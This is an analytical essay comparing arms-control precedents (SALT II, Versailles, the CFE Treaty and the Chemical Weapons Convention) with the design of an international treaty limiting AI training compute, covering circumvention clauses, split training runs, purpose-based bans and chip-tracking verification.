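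START I and New START, its 2010 successor, have no general ban on circumvention. They keep the ban on conflicting obligations and forbid transferring weapons limited by the treaties to third countries. They also exempt "patterns of cooperation" with a third state that existed when the parties signed. The best-known beneficiary was Britain, whose nuclear submarines carry American Trident missiles.

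The exemption for existing patterns of cooperation was tolerable because both sides knew what the cooperation with Britain involved. A similar exemption in an AI treaty would be riskier, because two governments could sign a vague computing partnership a week before the treaty and later claim that it covered whatever they wanted to do. A list of protected arrangements, with the number of chips in each, would be safer.

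### The SALT II dispute over cruise missiles

The Soviet Union had wanted much stronger wording. The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions* contains a working draft from November 1975, with each side's disputed proposals in brackets. One Soviet article would have banned any action that "could lead to" the agreement being weakened or circumvented. Another would have banned transferring strategic offensive arms to other states or helping to develop them, including by supplying components or blueprints.

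The chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, also asked for a statement to accompany the article on circumvention, in which the United States would promise not to build up its nuclear systems stationed within reach of Soviet territory and to reduce the ones it had. These systems were mainly American aircraft in and around Europe, which the agreement did not count. So Moscow was using the article partly to get a limit it had failed to get elsewhere in the talks. American officials planned to delete both articles and postpone the subject.

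The final treaty drops the ban on transfers and the words about actions that could lead to a weakening, keeping only the short promise not to circumvent. The two sides still disagreed about what that promise meant, above all for cruise missiles, which are small pilotless aircraft that carry a warhead. A protocol to SALT II barred both countries from deploying cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres on land or at sea until the end of 1981. It did not bind Britain or West Germany, which had not signed it. According to the Heritage Foundation's *European Reactions to SALT II*, the Soviet Union reportedly held that transferring cruise missiles or their technology in any form would be circumvention, while the United States insisted it would not.

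European governments had raised their worries at a NATO meeting in December 1977. NZPA-Reuter's *Some misgivings in Europe* reported that they generally supported the treaty but were uneasy about what it meant for their security. After the signing, the United States told its allies in a formal statement that Article XII only spelled out a duty that every party to a treaty already has, and added nothing to the specific limits. It said it would continue its existing cooperation with them and consider their requests for weapons and technology case by case.

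The U.S. Senate (1979) held hearings on the treaty that summer. Witnesses included former Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and Alexander Haig, NATO's former supreme commander in Europe. Critics of Article XII pointed out that an American statement to American allies did not bind Moscow, so the Soviet Union could protest every transfer, and a cautious president might refuse an ally to avoid the quarrel. The administration replied that Soviet negotiators had asked for an explicit ban on transfers and failed to get one, so they could hardly claim that the shorter clause contained it. The administration had the better legal argument, but the critics were probably right about the politics, since a vague clause can discourage a lawful act without anyone ruling on it.

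Nobody ever tested the clause. President Carter asked the Senate to delay its debate in January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* records that the treaty remained unratified. In December 1979, NATO had decided to station 464 American ground-launched cruise missiles in Europe. The United States kept control of them, so there was no transfer to dispute. The first missiles arrived in 1983, after the protocol's ban would have expired, so the expiry date did more than Article XII to determine what the United States could deploy.

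### What a general clause adds to good faith

The American statement reflected a respectable view among international lawyers. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) requires states to perform their treaties in good faith. When the International Law Commission drafted that rule, some members wanted to add that a party must not frustrate a treaty's object and purpose. The Commission left this out because it thought the good-faith rule clearly implied it. If so, a promise not to circumvent a treaty only restates an existing legal duty.

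Courts have sometimes enforced this duty without a special clause. In 1986, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had acted to defeat the object and purpose of its 1956 friendship treaty with Nicaragua by attacking Nicaraguan territory and imposing a trade embargo. In a 1997 ruling on a dispute over a dam on the Danube, the court said that good faith obliges parties to apply a treaty reasonably and in a way that allows it to achieve its purpose.

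But in a 1988 case between Nicaragua and Honduras, the court also held that good faith is "not in itself a source of obligation where none would otherwise exist". An accuser therefore has to point to a duty that the treaty already contains. Suppose an AI treaty bans large runs within each member's jurisdiction, and a member's engineers design a run that a non-member carries out in its own data centre. The model then comes back on a hard drive. The accused government would have a serious argument that it promised to restrain training at home and has done so, though that argument may well fail.

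With a clause like Article XII, the accuser no longer has to show that the treaty reaches beyond the border, because the treaty itself covers conduct through other states. The accuser still has to show that the engineers' help amounted to circumvention. The clause adds less against evasion that happens entirely at home, where the ordinary limits apply and states must already interpret them in good faith.

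How much a clause adds also depends on who applies it. SALT II sent disputes to the Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet delegates met in private. Neither delegation could outvote the other and there was no judge, so if the two sides read Article XII differently, each could keep its own reading. The same clause would add more to a treaty whose members had agreed to accept a panel's decision.

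A related duty applies before a treaty takes effect. According to Atomic Archive, once the two sides had signed SALT II, each had to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it made clear that it would not become a party. An AI agreement would need a firmer rule for the period between signature and entry into force. Developers would have a strong incentive to finish large runs before the limits applied, and a government could argue that a run that was still lawful did not defeat the agreement's purpose. A freeze on new runs from the date of signature would leave less room for that argument.

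### Germany after Versailles

The Treaty of Versailles (1919) limited the German army to 100,000 men and denied Germany tanks, poison gas, an air force and submarines. The bans differed in geographic scope. Article 191 forbade anyone to build or acquire submarines "in Germany", while Article 198 barred Germany's armed forces from having any air arm, wherever it was based.

In 1922, German shipbuilders including Krupp set up a design office in the Netherlands, the Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw (IvS). The German navy later secretly helped fund it. The firm designed submarines for Turkey, Finland and Spain. Foreign yards built them, and German specialists took part in the sea trials. One of the Finnish boats was the prototype for Germany's own small submarines, and the Spanish boat led to a larger type. Germany commissioned U-1, the first submarine of its new fleet, on 29 June 1935, eleven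 days after a naval agreement with Britain allowed it to have submarines again.

The Dutch office circumvented Article 191 almost without violating it, since the article applied only to Germany and the submarines went to other navies. Germany kept the knowledge of how to design and operate them. A developer who trains a model abroad keeps far more, because a copy of the finished model works as well as the original.

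The work in the Soviet Union was harder to defend, even though the Soviet government had not signed the Versailles treaty and had no duty to enforce it. From 1925, German pilots trained at an airfield near Lipetsk. German officers later trained with tanks near Kazan, where they called the prototypes tractors, and specialists from both countries tested chemical weapons at a site called Tomka. A secret school for military pilots breached Article 198 wherever it stood. Article 179 also required Germany to stop its nationals from joining foreign forces to help train them, or from going abroad to give military instruction. It was aimed at Germans who taught foreign armies, but its wording could also describe German instructors teaching other Germans at Lipetsk.

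Allied inspectors uncovered none of this, because they had no authority outside Germany. In December 1926, the Manchester Guardian reported on the military links with the Soviet Union, and the Social Democrat Philipp Scheidemann then described them in a speech to the German parliament. The government lost a vote of confidence the next day. The Allies had agreed only days before the speech to withdraw their inspectors, and did so on 31 January 1927.

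A second scandal broke in 1927, when a Berlin newspaper traced secret navy funds to a film company. The inquiry that followed also uncovered the navy's support for the Dutch design office. The defence minister resigned, but the submarine work went on. In 1931 a German court sentenced Carl von Ossietzky to 18 months in prison after the magazine he edited wrote about secret military aviation. Nobody enforced the treaty against the training sites, which closed in 1933 because relations with Moscow broke down after Hitler came to power.

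### Tanks beyond the Urals

In November 1990, 22 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty). It limited tanks, artillery, armoured combat vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. Equipment east of the Urals did not count toward these limits, and nobody had the right to inspect it.

Before the signing, the Soviet army moved a great deal of equipment across that line. Figures reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists show Soviet tanks, artillery and armoured vehicles in the treaty's zone falling from 141,780 in July 1988 to 63,870 in November 1990. Some of this drop came from destruction and exports. Soviet diplomats said that their country had destroyed, exported or converted more than 4,000 tanks since 1989 and sent another 8,000 to Asian divisions or to depots beyond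 the Urals. The Heritage Foundation's *Moscow's Actions Jeopardize Conventional Arms Control*, which appeared shortly before the signing, put the number of tanks moved at 15,000 or more. Units that had lost their equipment also dropped off the inspection lists, so the number of inspectable Soviet units fell from about 1,500 to fewer than 1,000.

The other governments saw the full extent of this on 18 November 1990, when all 22 delegations presented their military data in Vienna. American officials at first told President George H. W. Bush that the Soviet figures were 20,000 to 40,000 items too low. But the Soviet foreign minister had written to Washington in October, listing the equipment moved, and the numbers matched. By January 1991, American intelligence had cut its estimate of the gap to 2,000 or 3,000 items, and the complaint faded.

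The transfers were lawful, because the treaty was not yet in force and its zone ended at the Urals. They still left the Soviet Union with thousands of weapons that other governments had expected it to destroy. In June 1991, it promised to make up for part of this. Its *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) commits it to destroy or convert at least 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armoured vehicles and 7,000 pieces of artillery beyond the Urals by the end of 1995, with enough visible evidence for satellites to confirm the result.

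This promise had little legal weight. *A new START to begin with* (2024) explains that a state can withdraw a political statement at will, but that a clear and specific declaration can bind it if its intention to be bound is recognisable. The Soviet representative said what his country "will" do, and the documents around this treaty used "will" for political promises and "shall" for legal ones. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia reaches agreement on CFE* reports that Moscow agreed in 1996, after the deadline had passed, to honour the pledge.

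### Tanks that joined the navy

The data books also revealed a different manoeuvre, which nearly ended the treaty. The Soviet command had reassigned three army divisions to the naval infantry and given hundreds of tanks to a new coastal defence force. Together these forces held 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 pieces of artillery in the zone. The Strategic Rocket Forces, which guard and operate nuclear missiles, had another 1,701 armoured vehicles. Soviet diplomats argued that the treaty did not cover naval forces, so those forces' tanks did not count. They described the rocket troops' vehicles as internal security equipment, which the treaty exempted.

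Only the tanks' chain of command had changed, and many of the tanks were still in the same places. The same was true of the exercise that Russia later kept just below the limit for foreign observers, where only the chain of command was different. The other 21 governments all rejected the Soviet reading of the treaty. When Defence Minister Dmitry Yazov defended it to the American negotiator James Woolsey in Moscow, Woolsey told him that the United States would accept it "over my dead body". On 14 February 1991, Secretary of State James Baker announced that President Bush would not send the treaty to the Senate.

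That refusal had more effect than the legal arguments. Baker and Bush repeatedly appealed to Moscow that spring without success, but in May Mikhail Gorbachev sent his chief of general staff, Mikhail Moiseyev, to Washington with an offer. On 14 June the Soviet Union issued a legally binding statement, and the other 21 governments accepted it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements* shows that the drafters carefully avoided deciding who had been right. They described the disputed weapons as equipment "in the Treaty-limited categories", which left open whether the treaty limited them. The naval infantry and coastal forces kept their equipment, but the Soviet Union agreed to give up the same number of weapons elsewhere to keep its total within the treaty's limits. Half of the reductions had to take place inside the zone, including 467 of the 933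 tanks. Other countries could demand inspections of the naval units, although the units were not added to the regular inspection lists.

The statement also said that, in future, all land-based equipment of the limited kinds would count "irrespective of assignment", unless the documents listed an exemption. This worked better than a general ban on circumvention would have, because it closed the loophole that the Soviet command had exploited. After June 1991, moving a tank to a different service no longer affected whether it counted.

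The exemption for internal security forces survived, and the rocket troops kept their 1,701 vehicles outside the count under a fixed cap. According to one account, in the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security*, Moiseyev's American counterpart had suggested moving the disputed divisions to the interior ministry, where they would not count. The final text did not do that, but the suggestion shows that any exemption by type of organisation is tempting, even to the side that is complaining.

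### Why some disputes ended in a settlement

The Standing Consultative Commission had a good early record, though later disputes were harder to resolve. According to the Danish Peace Academy, every Soviet activity that the United States questioned under the first SALT agreements either stopped or turned out not to be a concern once more information was available.

One dispute concerned a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which American intelligence found in 1983. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory and facing outward, and this radar was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border. The Soviet Union claimed that it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty exempted. Another dispute concerned the SS-25 missile. SALT II let each side test and deploy one new type of light intercontinental missile, and a missile counted as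 new if its size or weight differed from an older one by more than 5%. The Soviet Union had already declared its new type, so it described the SS-25 as an improved version of the older SS-13.

| Dispute | How other states learned of it | Pressure on the accused state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| German military work abroad, 1922–33 | Newspapers and a speech in parliament | Very little | Continued until 1933 |
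| Krasnoyarsk radar, 1983–89 | Satellite images | The United States would not conclude new treaties while it stood | Moscow admitted a violation and dismantled it |
| SS-25 missile, from 1983 | Monitoring of test flights | The United States threatened to drop the SALT II limits | No agreement, and the United States exceeded the limits in 1986 |
| Soviet naval infantry, 1990–91 | Exchange of data | The United States withheld ratification | Settled in seven months |

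Disputes were easier to settle when both sides could check the physical facts. Nobody could dispute where the Krasnoyarsk radar stood, and the Soviet Union had listed the naval infantry's tanks itself. The SS-25 case depended on how much weight the older SS-13 could carry, and only the Soviet Union had full data on that. The 5% rule was precise, but the two governments had never agreed on the SS-13 figure it applied to. An AI treaty that let a developer increase an existing model's training compute by a set percentage would have the same weakness unless inspectors had already recorded the original amount.

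The accused government also has to want something that the others can withhold. Gorbachev needed the CFE Treaty and good relations with the West, and because the treaty was still unratified, Washington could simply wait. With Weimar Germany, the Allies had already given up their leverage by agreeing to remove their inspectors. New START shows how little leverage remains when relations fail altogether. The treaty counted the warheads actually on each missile, so inspectors had to check them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* records that the United States accused Russia of refusing inspections in January 2023, and that Russia suspended its participation the next month. The treaty expired in February 2026.

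The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated most of the CFE settlement between themselves, and Germany, Hungary, Poland and Czechoslovakia complained that the two were deciding matters that belonged to all the parties. An AI agreement that depended on the United States and China would probably produce similar complaints, particularly from countries that host large data centres.

Compensation is the hardest part of the CFE settlement to copy. The Soviet Union could keep the disputed tanks and destroy others because tanks are largely interchangeable and the total was what mattered. A government caught with undeclared chips could hand over an equal number, but that would not undo a forbidden model it had already trained. A dispute over a split run therefore has to be settled before the run ends. The naval infantry dispute took seven months to settle, which might be fast enough to interrupt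 a year-long run on seven small sites but would be much too slow for a developer who rented 970 chips and finished in a month.

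## The Chemical Weapons Convention's general purpose criterion

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans chemicals according to what their holder intends to do with them, a rule known as the general purpose criterion. Arms control treaties can limit missiles and tanks by counting them because they have hardly any civilian use, but many chemicals used as weapons also have ordinary industrial uses. Chlorine and phosgene were both war gases in the First World War, yet waterworks disinfect drinking water with chlorine and factories use phosgene to make plastics. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, counted 193 member states in December 2025 and reports that the last declared stockpiles were destroyed in 2023.

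The Convention's ban on chemical weapons has no minimum quantity, so a government violates it whether it makes a weapon in ten small batches or in a single large factory. An AI agreement could back its compute limits with a similar rule.

### A ban based on intended use

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the Convention and publishes its text. Under Article II, any toxic chemical is a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". A toxic chemical is one whose action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. The rule also covers precursors, the ingredients used at any stage of making a toxic chemical.

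The treaty permits four groups of purposes. The first is industry, farming, medicine, research and other peaceful activities, and the second is protection against toxic chemicals. The third is military uses of chemicals that don't depend on their toxicity, such as rocket fuel. The fourth is law enforcement, "including domestic riot control".

The types and quantities of chemicals held must also be consistent with the permitted purpose the holder names. A waterworks can store as much chlorine as it needs to treat its water, but an army base with no water to treat could not justify 50 tonnes of chlorine that way. Inspectors can check types and quantities against physical facts, so they don't have to rely on stated intentions.

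Article II has a separate rule for munitions and other devices "specifically designed" to do harm by releasing toxic chemicals. An empty shell built to hold nerve gas is a chemical weapon because of its design, even if its owner has no nerve gas.

Article I forbids members to develop, produce, acquire, keep or use chemical weapons under any circumstances, or to help anyone else do so. The ban on helping would cover a chemist who designs a weapon for a country that never joined the convention. It is about as broad as the ban on helping that the Soviet Union failed to get into SALT II.

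Under the Convention's general purpose criterion, only the intended use of a chemical matters. The reason someone divided an activity is irrelevant, unlike under the purpose tests in tax and banking law.

### The schedules and their thresholds

Inspectors can't visit every business that handles poisonous chemicals, so the Convention lists the chemicals of most concern in three schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. The schedules determine who has to file declarations and which sites the OPCW routinely inspects. They "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", according to the annex text reproduced by the Parliament of Canada, so an unlisted chemical can still be a weapon.

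| Category | Example | Declaration required above | Routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | 100 grams a year for research or medicine | Any declared facility |
| Schedule 2, most tightly controlled | BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kilogram a year | 10 kilograms |
| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | Amiton | 100 kilograms | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, precursors | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
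| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Many pesticides | 30 tonnes of one chemical per plant | 200 tonnes per plant |
| All unlisted organic chemicals together | Many solvents | 200 tonnes per site | Any site above 200 tonnes |

Schedule 1 has the strictest rules. Under the Federation of American Scientists' version, a country may never hold more than one tonne of these chemicals in total or acquire more than one tonne in a year. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine don't have to declare it, but their output still counts towards the country's one-tonne limit. Splitting the work among many tiny laboratories would therefore not help a country exceed the limit. The IAEA's limit on exempted nuclear material works the same way.

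FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires a declaration for Schedule 2 chemicals if a plant passed the threshold in any of the previous three years or expects to in the next. A plant that makes 900 kilograms a year of a chemical with a one-tonne threshold never has to declare it. Sites that declare must also give the purpose of the production and report what they sold or exported, which inspectors can compare with the quantities. Inspectors may spend up to 96 hours at a site and have access to records that help show whether anyone has diverted the chemical.

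Checks on unlisted chemicals are much lighter. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the OPCW picks sites at random, gives five days' notice and normally stays no longer than a day. The combined limit for these sites and those with Schedule 3 chemicals is three inspections a year plus 5% of the number of sites a country has declared, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 100 such sites would have at most eight inspections a year.

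The declaration rules don't cover chlorine. It isn't among the 17 Schedule 3 chemicals listed in the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance notes* (2025), and it isn't an organic chemical because it contains no carbon. A factory can produce a million tonnes of it without a declaration under these rules, but even one cylinder is a chemical weapon if someone intends to gas people with it.

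### Production divided among small plants

Suppose a government wants 100 tonnes of an unlisted phosphorus compound as an ingredient for a weapon, and orders 25 tonnes from each of four plants. No plant exceeds the 30-tonne threshold. Even if all four are on one site that makes little else, the total is about half the site's 200-tonne declaration threshold. The treaty doesn't require national totals for unlisted chemicals, so the OPCW would receive no report, and the government would have broken no reporting rule.

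A government that splits production of 100 tonnes of a compound among several plants, so that none has to declare it, still breaks the Convention's main ban if it intends the compound for a forbidden use. Because of that intent, all of the compound counts as chemical weapons, from the first kilogram. If the same plants made the same compound for flame retardants, it would not be a weapon, and they would still have nothing to declare. The splitting only keeps the plants off the list from which the OPCW chooses sites to inspect.

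Dividing production is less effective for listed chemicals. In one of the UK government's examples, three plants on a site are expected to make 20, 5 and 15 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical. All three must file details because the site's total of 40 tonnes is above the threshold. Moving the plants to separate sites would avoid this. For Schedule 2 chemicals, however, governments must also declare a national total once production across the country passes the threshold, according to a table from NACWC, India's national authority for the Convention. If three sites each made 600 kilograms of a precursor with a one-tonne threshold, none would have to declare it, but the government would have to report 1.8 tonnes. It could do so only if its laws required small producers to report to it.

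### Chlorine in Syria and Sudan

Syria joined the Convention in 2013 and gave up a declared stockpile of about 1,300 tonnes. Reports of chlorine attacks began the next spring. An OPCW team concluded that year that chlorine had been used as a weapon in several northern villages, but it had no authority to say who was responsible. A joint UN-OPCW team later blamed the Syrian military for three chlorine attacks, but Russia vetoed the team's renewal in 2017. OPCW members then voted to let the organisation identify perpetrators itself.

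Its best-known finding concerns Douma, near Damascus, where chlorine killed 43 people in April 2018. The investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two chlorine cylinders on apartment buildings. They relied on chemical samples, the damage to the cylinders and roofs, witness accounts and computer models of the impact. Syria and Russia rejected the conclusion. Once the investigators had established how the cylinders arrived, they didn't need a written order to show the purpose, because dropping cylinders on apartment buildings serves no legitimate use of chlorine, such as water treatment.

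Under the general purpose criterion, no one could argue in this case that chlorine was lawful because it was unlisted, but the criterion did not prevent its use. The finding on Douma came in January 2023, almost five years after the attack. Syria's original declaration was also incomplete. AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (May 2026) reported that an OPCW team had found dozens of undeclared bombs, rockets and other munitions. The team had help from the authorities that replaced the government that hid them.

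Recent allegations against Sudan involve a different kind of evidence. Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026), an article by the Russian state news agency, summarises a Washington Post investigation based on videos, documents and text messages. According to the investigation, the Sudanese authorities secretly stockpiled chlorine weapons, tested chlorine bombs and drew up a list of targets. If the material is genuine, the bomb tests and target list would establish the stockpile's purpose even without an attack. But the material came from a newspaper, not from inspectors. In 2025, Sudan's government rejected American accusations that it had used chemical weapons.

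The OPCW has offered Sudan technical help to investigate, and some members have formally asked Sudan for an explanation. Matiashe (2026) reports in *Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure on Sudan Over Chemical Weapons* that in November 2026 Sudan failed to keep its seat on the Executive Council, which is examining the allegations. Rwanda lost its seat at the same time, so Sudan's loss is weak evidence of what other governments believe.

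### Novichok agents before and after 2019

Novichok agents are nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed from the 1970s onward. The Russian chemist Vil Mirzayanov revealed the programme in 1992, before the Convention opened for signature, but the Convention's schedules still did not list the agents in March 2018, when someone put one on the front door handle of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in Salisbury, England. Skripal and his daughter survived, but another woman died that July after coming across a discarded perfume bottle containing the poison.

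The OPCW sent a team at Britain's request and confirmed which chemical was used. Nobody seriously argued that the attack was legal because the agent was unlisted, since putting a nerve agent on a door handle has no permitted purpose. The dispute was about who had put it there. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied responsibility.

The absence of Novichok agents from the convention's schedules did affect reporting. The agents contain phosphorus, so a plant had to report one only if it made more than 30 tonnes in a year. In November 2019, members changed the schedules for the first time and added Novichok agents to Schedule 1. This cut the threshold for a research laboratory to 100 grams, 300,000 times lower. Under OPCW guidance (2020), the operator of a new facility must also declare it at least 180 days before work starts there.

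The Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill from a nerve agent in August 2020, two months after the change took effect. The OPCW found that the substance resembled the newly listed agents but was not listed itself. The ban still covered it because of the general purpose criterion. Without that criterion, a chemist could have avoided the ban by changing a few atoms, much as a developer might find a training method that the counting rules don't mention.

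### Anaesthetics as police weapons

In October 2002, armed Chechens took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into the building, which they said was based on fentanyl, and then stormed it. More than 120 hostages died, most of them from the gas. Although Russia's purpose was known, governments disagreed about whether the Convention allowed this use of the gas.

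The treaty permits law enforcement "including" riot control. It defines riot control agents narrowly, requiring that their effects wear off soon after exposure ends, as with tear gas. Some governments inferred from the word "including" that police could use other chemicals too. Opponents replied that nobody can control the dose each person in a crowd inhales, and that a broad exception would let armies develop new weapons by calling them police equipment.

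In December 2021, members voted by 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions, that spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system into the air is inconsistent with law enforcement. Russia and China voted against. Members had taken 19 years to interpret one of only four groups of exceptions, even though there was no secret to uncover. An AI treaty would need a much faster way to settle what its exceptions mean.

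### The unused challenge inspection

Any member of the Convention can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, declared or not. The accused state can't refuse, although the Executive Council can stop the inspection within 12 hours if three-quarters of its members agree. Challenge inspections should be the natural way to investigate production split among small plants.

No member requested a challenge inspection in the 28 years covered by the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Members have also never used the Convention's procedure for investigating alleged use of chemical weapons, though they have asked for ad hoc missions, including in Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Germany and Britain. In October 2025, the OPCW told its Executive Council that only member states can start an investigation (OPCW, 2025),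 so its staff can't open one on their own.

Governments probably hesitate because an accuser may have to reveal its intelligence, would be embarrassed if the search found nothing, and could face a demand for an inspection in return. There is no record of how well the procedure works. Since 1997, outsiders have established a forbidden purpose only because of an attack, a leak or the cooperation of a government, such as Syria's new one, that wanted the truth to come out.

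### A ban on training for forbidden capabilities

An AI treaty couldn't simply copy Article II. The article starts from a class of substances that chemists can identify in a laboratory and then exempts those with permitted uses. The equivalent for AI would be to ban all training except for listed purposes, which would require millions of ordinary users to justify themselves. It would be more practical to list the forbidden capabilities, such as designing a more contagious virus, attacking power grids without human help or, for a treaty with MIRI's aims, taking over AI research. The clause might read:

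> No party shall train an AI model to give it a forbidden capability, or help anyone else do so, whatever the amount of compute, the number of sites or their location. A claim that training has another purpose counts only if the data, the methods and the amount of compute are consistent with that purpose.

The second sentence adapts the Convention's condition on types and quantities. If a hospital said it was training a model to read X-rays, inspectors would not expect its training data to include a large collection of software for breaking into computer networks.

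This ban could cover training that no numerical rule covers. Suppose a firm takes a public model and trains it further with 5 × 10^21 FLOP, rewarding the model each time it breaks into a simulated power grid and shuts the grid down. Sixteen H100s could do this in about nine days. The MIRI draft would not restrict this run, because the run uses half the compute at which reporting begins and the site is too small to need declaring. A purpose-based ban would forbid the run whether the firm used one building or nine. Moving the run to a non-member's data centre would not avoid the ban, because the clause applies to any location.

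Inspectors would need evidence of what the developer intended. They could examine the training data, the behaviour that earned rewards and the tests used to choose between versions of the model. A company that tested every version for its skill at attacking power grids and kept the best one would find it hard to claim that the skill was accidental. A simulated grid that rewards successful attacks would also be some evidence of intent, though weaker than an empty gas shell, which is useful only for delivering gas. A grid operator might build the same simulation to find weak points in its own grid.

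The numerical limits would still be necessary. A company that trained a general assistant with 2 × 10^24 FLOP would break the MIRI draft's ban but might have no forbidden capability in mind, so only a limit on compute would stop that run.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows the danger of relying on purpose alone. It bans biological agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, much like Article II, but it has no declaration thresholds and no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to write it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, which Russia acknowledged only in 1992. Without routine reports on what laboratories were making, other governments had little evidence for checking Soviet claims of peaceful research.

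### Where chemicals and AI differ

A chemical plant usually makes a few products, and the customers for each can confirm what they use it for. A general-purpose AI model may write software, translate contracts and answer medical questions. Its developer could truthfully describe the purpose as "a better assistant", which would permit almost any training. The exception for protection is even harder to apply, because defending a network requires finding its weaknesses, and a model that can find them can also help an attacker.

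The Convention can allow protective work with nerve agents because it limits the quantity. A few kilograms are enough to test gas masks but not to fight a war. A quantity limit wouldn't work for a dangerous AI model, because anyone who has one copy can make thousands. An AI treaty that allowed defensive training would have to control who had access to the finished model, and for how long.

A chemist generally knows what a reaction will produce, but a model's capabilities are hard to predict, which is why Scher and colleagues chose to limit compute. A company could train a model to program better and end up with one that is also very good at breaking into computers. The company would not have violated a ban on training models to hack, even though its model would be just as dangerous as one trained for that purpose.

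The Convention's rule for accidental production could also help in an AI treaty. Under Article II, a factory doesn't count as a weapons plant merely because it makes a Schedule 1 chemical as an unavoidable by-product, provided that the by-product is no more than 3% of total output and the factory is open to declaration and inspection. A model's hacking skill can't be measured as a percentage of its abilities, but an AI treaty could still require declaration and inspection. Developers would have to test for forbidden capabilities during training, report any they found, and stop until inspectors agreed on what to do with the model. The Convention forbids keeping chemical weapons as well as making them, and under these rules a company that found a forbidden capability and secretly kept the model would similarly be violating the AI treaty on purpose, whatever it had intended at the start.

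Quantity is much weaker evidence of intent in AI than in chemistry. Large stocks of a toxic chemical with no matching industry need an explanation, but 10^24 FLOP could go into a chatbot, a protein model or a cyberweapon. A small training run may be more worrying than a large one if it adds a dangerous capability to a public model. The amount of compute can still show that an explanation is implausible, for instance if a company claims to have spent 9 × 10^23 FLOP on a program that sorts customer emails. But it doesn't suggest a forbidden purpose on its own, as 50 tonnes of chlorine at an army base would.

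*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, names Garcia, Hickey, Maas, and Scharre and Lamberth among those who draw on the history of arms control, including the Convention, to explore agreements on military AI. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) compares the Convention with agreements on nuclear materials, biological weapons and exports. It focuses mainly on the powers and governance of treaty bodies and how they respond to violations, and it strongly emphasizes verification. That emphasis fits the record in Syria, where the rule was clear but it was hard to find out what the government had done.

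Scharre and Lamberth, who are also among the more cautious, point out in their 2022 work on AI and arms control that AI is widely available, has many civilian uses and is hard to verify from the outside. These objections are especially strong against a purpose test, because one building full of chips may be training a harmless model while an identical building trains a forbidden one. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty based on a compute threshold instead of purpose. Above the threshold, auditors would examine the models and the developers' security, with power to pause development if the risk is too high. Auditors could then judge a model by what it can do, but they would not see the nine-day run on sixteen chips, because it would fall below the threshold.

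A list of forbidden capabilities would also need frequent revision. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* cites Hausenloy and Dennis's concern that AI may develop faster than institutions can respond. In chemical weapons control, diplomats took 27 years to list the Novichok agents after Mirzayanov revealed them. The delay did limited legal damage because Article II defines toxic chemicals by their effects, so the ban already covered agents still unknown to diplomats. Drafters of an AI treaty could similarly define a forbidden capability by the harm it makes possible, such as a regional blackout, and leave the particular techniques and tests to an annex that members can change by vote.

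## Detecting and proving a split run

To prove that someone split a training run, inspectors must show that the sites exist and that they trained the same model. Evidence of one may not prove the other. For example, inspectors may find sixteen H100s at a bank and sixteen at a university, though the two sites have never exchanged data. A defector may hand over the logs of a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP without knowing where the chips were.

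Much of the published work on this problem builds on *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). It proposed that chips log traces of what they compute, that developers keep records to explain those traces, and that governments track every chip from the factory so that inspectors know where to look. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) considered satellites, energy monitoring, customs data and whistleblowers as ways to find undeclared sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) arranged its checks in six layers, based on the chips, on equipment outside the chips and on staff.

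*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Seven include a register of chip locations, six satellites, and four interviews or other human intelligence. A 2025 report by Ben Harack and colleagues for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative includes all three. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as a limit on compute falls, finding hidden sites becomes infeasible before tracking new chips or supervising known sites does.

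### Production and sales records

Chips are easiest to count at the plants that make them. In 2023, according to Shavit, fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could produce chips advanced enough for efficient training. An international body could count the output of those plants and follow each chip to its first owner. If chips went missing on the way, whoever last held them would be responsible. This works however small the final site is, because inspectors follow the chips and don't have to find the building.

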